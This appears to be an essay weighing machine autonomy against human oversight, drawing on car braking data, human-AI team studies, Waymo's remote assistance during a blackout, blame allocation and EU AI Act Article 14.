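Crash data from cars suggest that automatic braking prevents more collisions than only warning the driver. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (Cicchino, 2017) compared cars with and without these systems. Warnings alone cut the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle ahead by 27%, and warnings combined with automatic braking cut it by 50%. The cars and their buyers may have differed in other ways, but drivers' reaction time makes the gap plausible. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react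 travels 21 metres before braking, then needs only another 12 metres to stop if they brake hard.

The car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had factory-installed emergency braking, but Uber disabled it while its own software was driving. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the factory system on. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

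These cases have something in common besides speed: acting unnecessarily costs much less than waiting. If p is the probability that the danger is real, a machine should act at once when

p × harm from waiting > (1 − p) × harm from acting needlessly

Suppose a needless reactor shutdown costs $2 million and a meltdown costs $100 billion. Shutting down is then worthwhile if the chance of a meltdown is more than about 1 in 50,000. The same rule is a reason against Boeing's original design of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that also acted without waiting for the pilots. A needless activation could itself destroy the aircraft, and MCAS relied on a single sensor to determine whether the danger was real.

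### When human judgement makes the result worse

A person with plenty of time can still make a machine's decision worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. Effects are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the combination did worse.

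| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI | +0.46 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than both did together. In one set of experiments, the combination scored lower than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews (people 55%, AI 73%, combination 69%) but higher than either alone at identifying birds (people 81%, AI 73%, combination 90%). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference.

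In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. For a task with two possible answers, the reviewer changes the AI's accuracy by

(share of answers that are wrong × share of those the reviewer corrects) − (share that are right × share of those the reviewer spoils)

A reviewer who corrects 90% of an AI's wrong answers and changes 1% of its right answers to wrong ones adds almost 24 percentage points of accuracy if the AI is right 73% of the time. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy by about 0.1 points. As AI improves, a reviewer has to become much more selective to avoid lowering accuracy. This calculation treats missing an error and spoiling a right answer as equally bad. If missing an error were ten times as bad, the reviewer would be well worth having even with the 99% accurate AI.

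There are further reasons for caution about the −0.23. A company can use the better of the two only if it knows beforehand which one that is. Picking the higher of two measured scores also favours whichever scored well by chance, which biases the comparison slightly against the combination. And the experiments measured average performance on tasks the researchers had chosen, whereas the argument from incomplete understanding is about cases nobody thought to include.

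The AI systems in these experiments are old by now. More recent studies suggest that the result depends heavily on how people and AI share the work:

- Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. The chatbots alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using them did so in under 35%, no better than people without them. Here the person had to describe the problem and pick out the useful part of the reply.
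- In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI sorted breast scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists then read most scans once and the riskiest twice, instead of reading all of them twice. Results published in 2025 showed 29% more cancers detected and 44% fewer readings. The trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.
- In Anthropic's 2026 experiment with dangerous commands, adding the human reviewers to the automatic check would have stopped slightly more of them. The reviewers could only add refusals, so they couldn't make the check miss more, although they could block harmless commands.

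The first study shows that the problem persists with newer AI. The other two suggest that it can be partly remedied by giving people a separate part of the job or the power to stop the machine, instead of the final say on everything. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest dividing tasks, but only 3 of the 106 experiments they reviewed had tried this, and the results were inconclusive.

### Waymo's queue for human confirmation

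When the software in one of Waymo's driverless taxis has low confidence about what to do, it can send a question to a remote agent, who answers but doesn't normally steer. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions.

The cars were already programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But they sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution from the company's early days. The requests arrived faster than the agents could answer, and each waiting car blocked part of the road.

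Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that lights had begun to fail by noon, but that requests surged only at about 5 p.m. The company suspended its service at about 5:55. Waymo reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, totaling at least 53 hours. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

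A remote team that copes on a normal day can quickly fall behind when requests surge. Suppose ten agents take 20 seconds per request, so together they answer 30 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, they have time to spare. At 40 a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars every minute, and a car that joins it after half an hour waits 10 minutes. Staffing for average demand fails in a power cut because many cars need help at the same time. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some of the stalled taxis were also blocking each other, which is hard to sort out if agents treat each car separately.

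A human answer can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a human agent a query about whether the bus's signals were active. According to the NTSB, the agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the agent's mistake was an ordinary one, but it caused a car that had already stopped to drive on.

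#### The crash record

Waymo's crash figures strengthen the case for letting its cars act without waiting for a person. The company counted 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 and compared its cars' crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
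| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo chose the method, but the method uses crash reports that federal rules require and that others can check. The benchmark adjusts for where in each city the cars drive. It also corrects for unreported human crashes in the "any injury" row. The other two rows lack this correction, which probably makes human drivers look safer in those rows than they are. A gap this large is unlikely to come from the method alone.

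The figures count only crashes, so they leave out incidents such as a taxi blocking a fire engine. The benchmark also excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' reservation that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Most important, the cars could ask people for help, and the company that runs them can suspend its service. The figures therefore show that the cars handle sudden danger well without a driver, but not how they would perform with no human help at all.

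Nobody outside the driverless-vehicle companies can work out how much their remote staff help. In 2026, seven of these companies answered questions about their remote staff for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, but all seven refused to disclose how often the staff step in.

### Who takes the blame

Keeping a person in charge can also protect a bad system from criticism. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. He also argued that relying on this oversight legitimises flawed algorithms that an agency might otherwise have to fix or abandon. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works.

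*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the nearest person often absorbs the blame when a whole system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Its main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447. The Tempe crash also fits, since prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The operator had been using a phone and deserved some of the blame, but blaming only the operator left out Uber's part in the crash.

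Überlingen is a more mixed example. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed the controller. But the official investigation blamed the company's management as well as the controller's late instruction, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four other employees, including managers. Investigators and courts can hold people responsible beyond the operator closest to the accident, though in this case it took them years.

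#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act provides a test of both arguments. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Cars and aircraft mostly come under separate laws. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do this must be able to:

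- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system with a button or similar means that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system remotely identifies someone from their face or other physical features, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

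Article 14 sets no response time. The same wording applies whether an operator has two days or two seconds to press a stop button. A regulator could argue that two seconds is too short for effective oversight, since oversight measures have to match the risks and the system's autonomy, but the company would have no number to design for. The nuclear guidance on manual actions is much more demanding, because it calls for comparing the time operators have been shown to need, plus a margin, with the time available.

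Green's first objection therefore largely stands. The article requires oversight that can be effective, but not a trial showing that overseers catch errors. Making people aware of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. The doctors in Pakistan who scored lower after receiving wrong advice had all taken a course on using AI. Green's second objection applies less well. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy, testing and risk management, so a company can't lawfully substitute a human overseer for these.

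The Act also addresses part of Elish's concern. It places duties on the companies that build and use the system, and the company using it must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. After an accident, though, that company can still blame its employee for not pressing the button. A required response time would make this defence harder, because investigators could check whether anyone could have pressed the button in time.

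Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Companies need to check the current timetable before relying on the original dates.

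### Seconds for machines, minutes to months for people

One reply to these arguments is to divide the work by time. Machines act within seconds, and people keep the power to stop, limit and redesign the system over minutes to months. People can then still deal with problems the designers missed, without having to act faster than they can think.

Waymo already works roughly like this. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an agent in the United States, and about 250 if the agent is overseas. At 50 km/h, a car travels 4 to 7 metres while a question and its answer are in transit, and the agent also needs time to read the question. Agents therefore cannot help a car avoid a child who runs into the road. But people did suspend the service during the power cut. Engineers then gave the cars information about blackouts so that the cars ask agents for help less often, and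 set up an alert for sudden surges in requests.

People need this slower kind of control because new situations keep appearing. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars meeting events they have no set response for as the fleet expands. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again on 18 November 2026 after taxis got stuck on flooded streets. A day earlier, state regulators had barred its cars from California freeways after a series of safety incidents, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). The crash benchmark excludes freeways, so it could not have revealed a problem there.

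Letting a machine act first and a person step in later fails when the machine's fast action causes the harm. If software is pushing an aircraft's nose down, someone who can ground that aircraft type the following week can't help the crew. Designers then have to make the fast action safer, for instance by requiring two sensors to agree or limiting how far the software can move a control.

Relying on a person to stop the system also works badly when every copy has the same fault. A bad update to self-driving cars can affect thousands of them before anyone decides to withdraw it. People can still stop the cars, but most of the damage may already be done. Stopping can also do harm. Driverless taxis that halt during a blackout block roads that ambulances need, so a fleet needs somewhere safe to go as well as a stop command.

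Some emergencies fall between the two time scales. The crew of flight 447 had about a minute to make sense of confusing instruments, while the computers lacked the reliable data they needed to keep flying the plane. Similarly, a driverless taxi that can't determine what to do at a junction blocks the road until someone answers its request for help. Dividing the work by time doesn't help in these cases unless engineers design the machine to operate for longer without help or give the person a clearer explanation of the situation.

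Finally, people have to use the slower powers, which OpenAI's staff failed to do before the Hugging Face breach. Redesign can be slow even when the fault is known. Before the Überlingen collision, engineers had developed a change to TCAS to make it reverse its instructions when one aircraft didn't follow them. Eurocontrol found that the change would have kept the two aircraft apart if the Boeing crew had obeyed the new instruction. European rules did not require existing airliners to have the improved version until December 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision.
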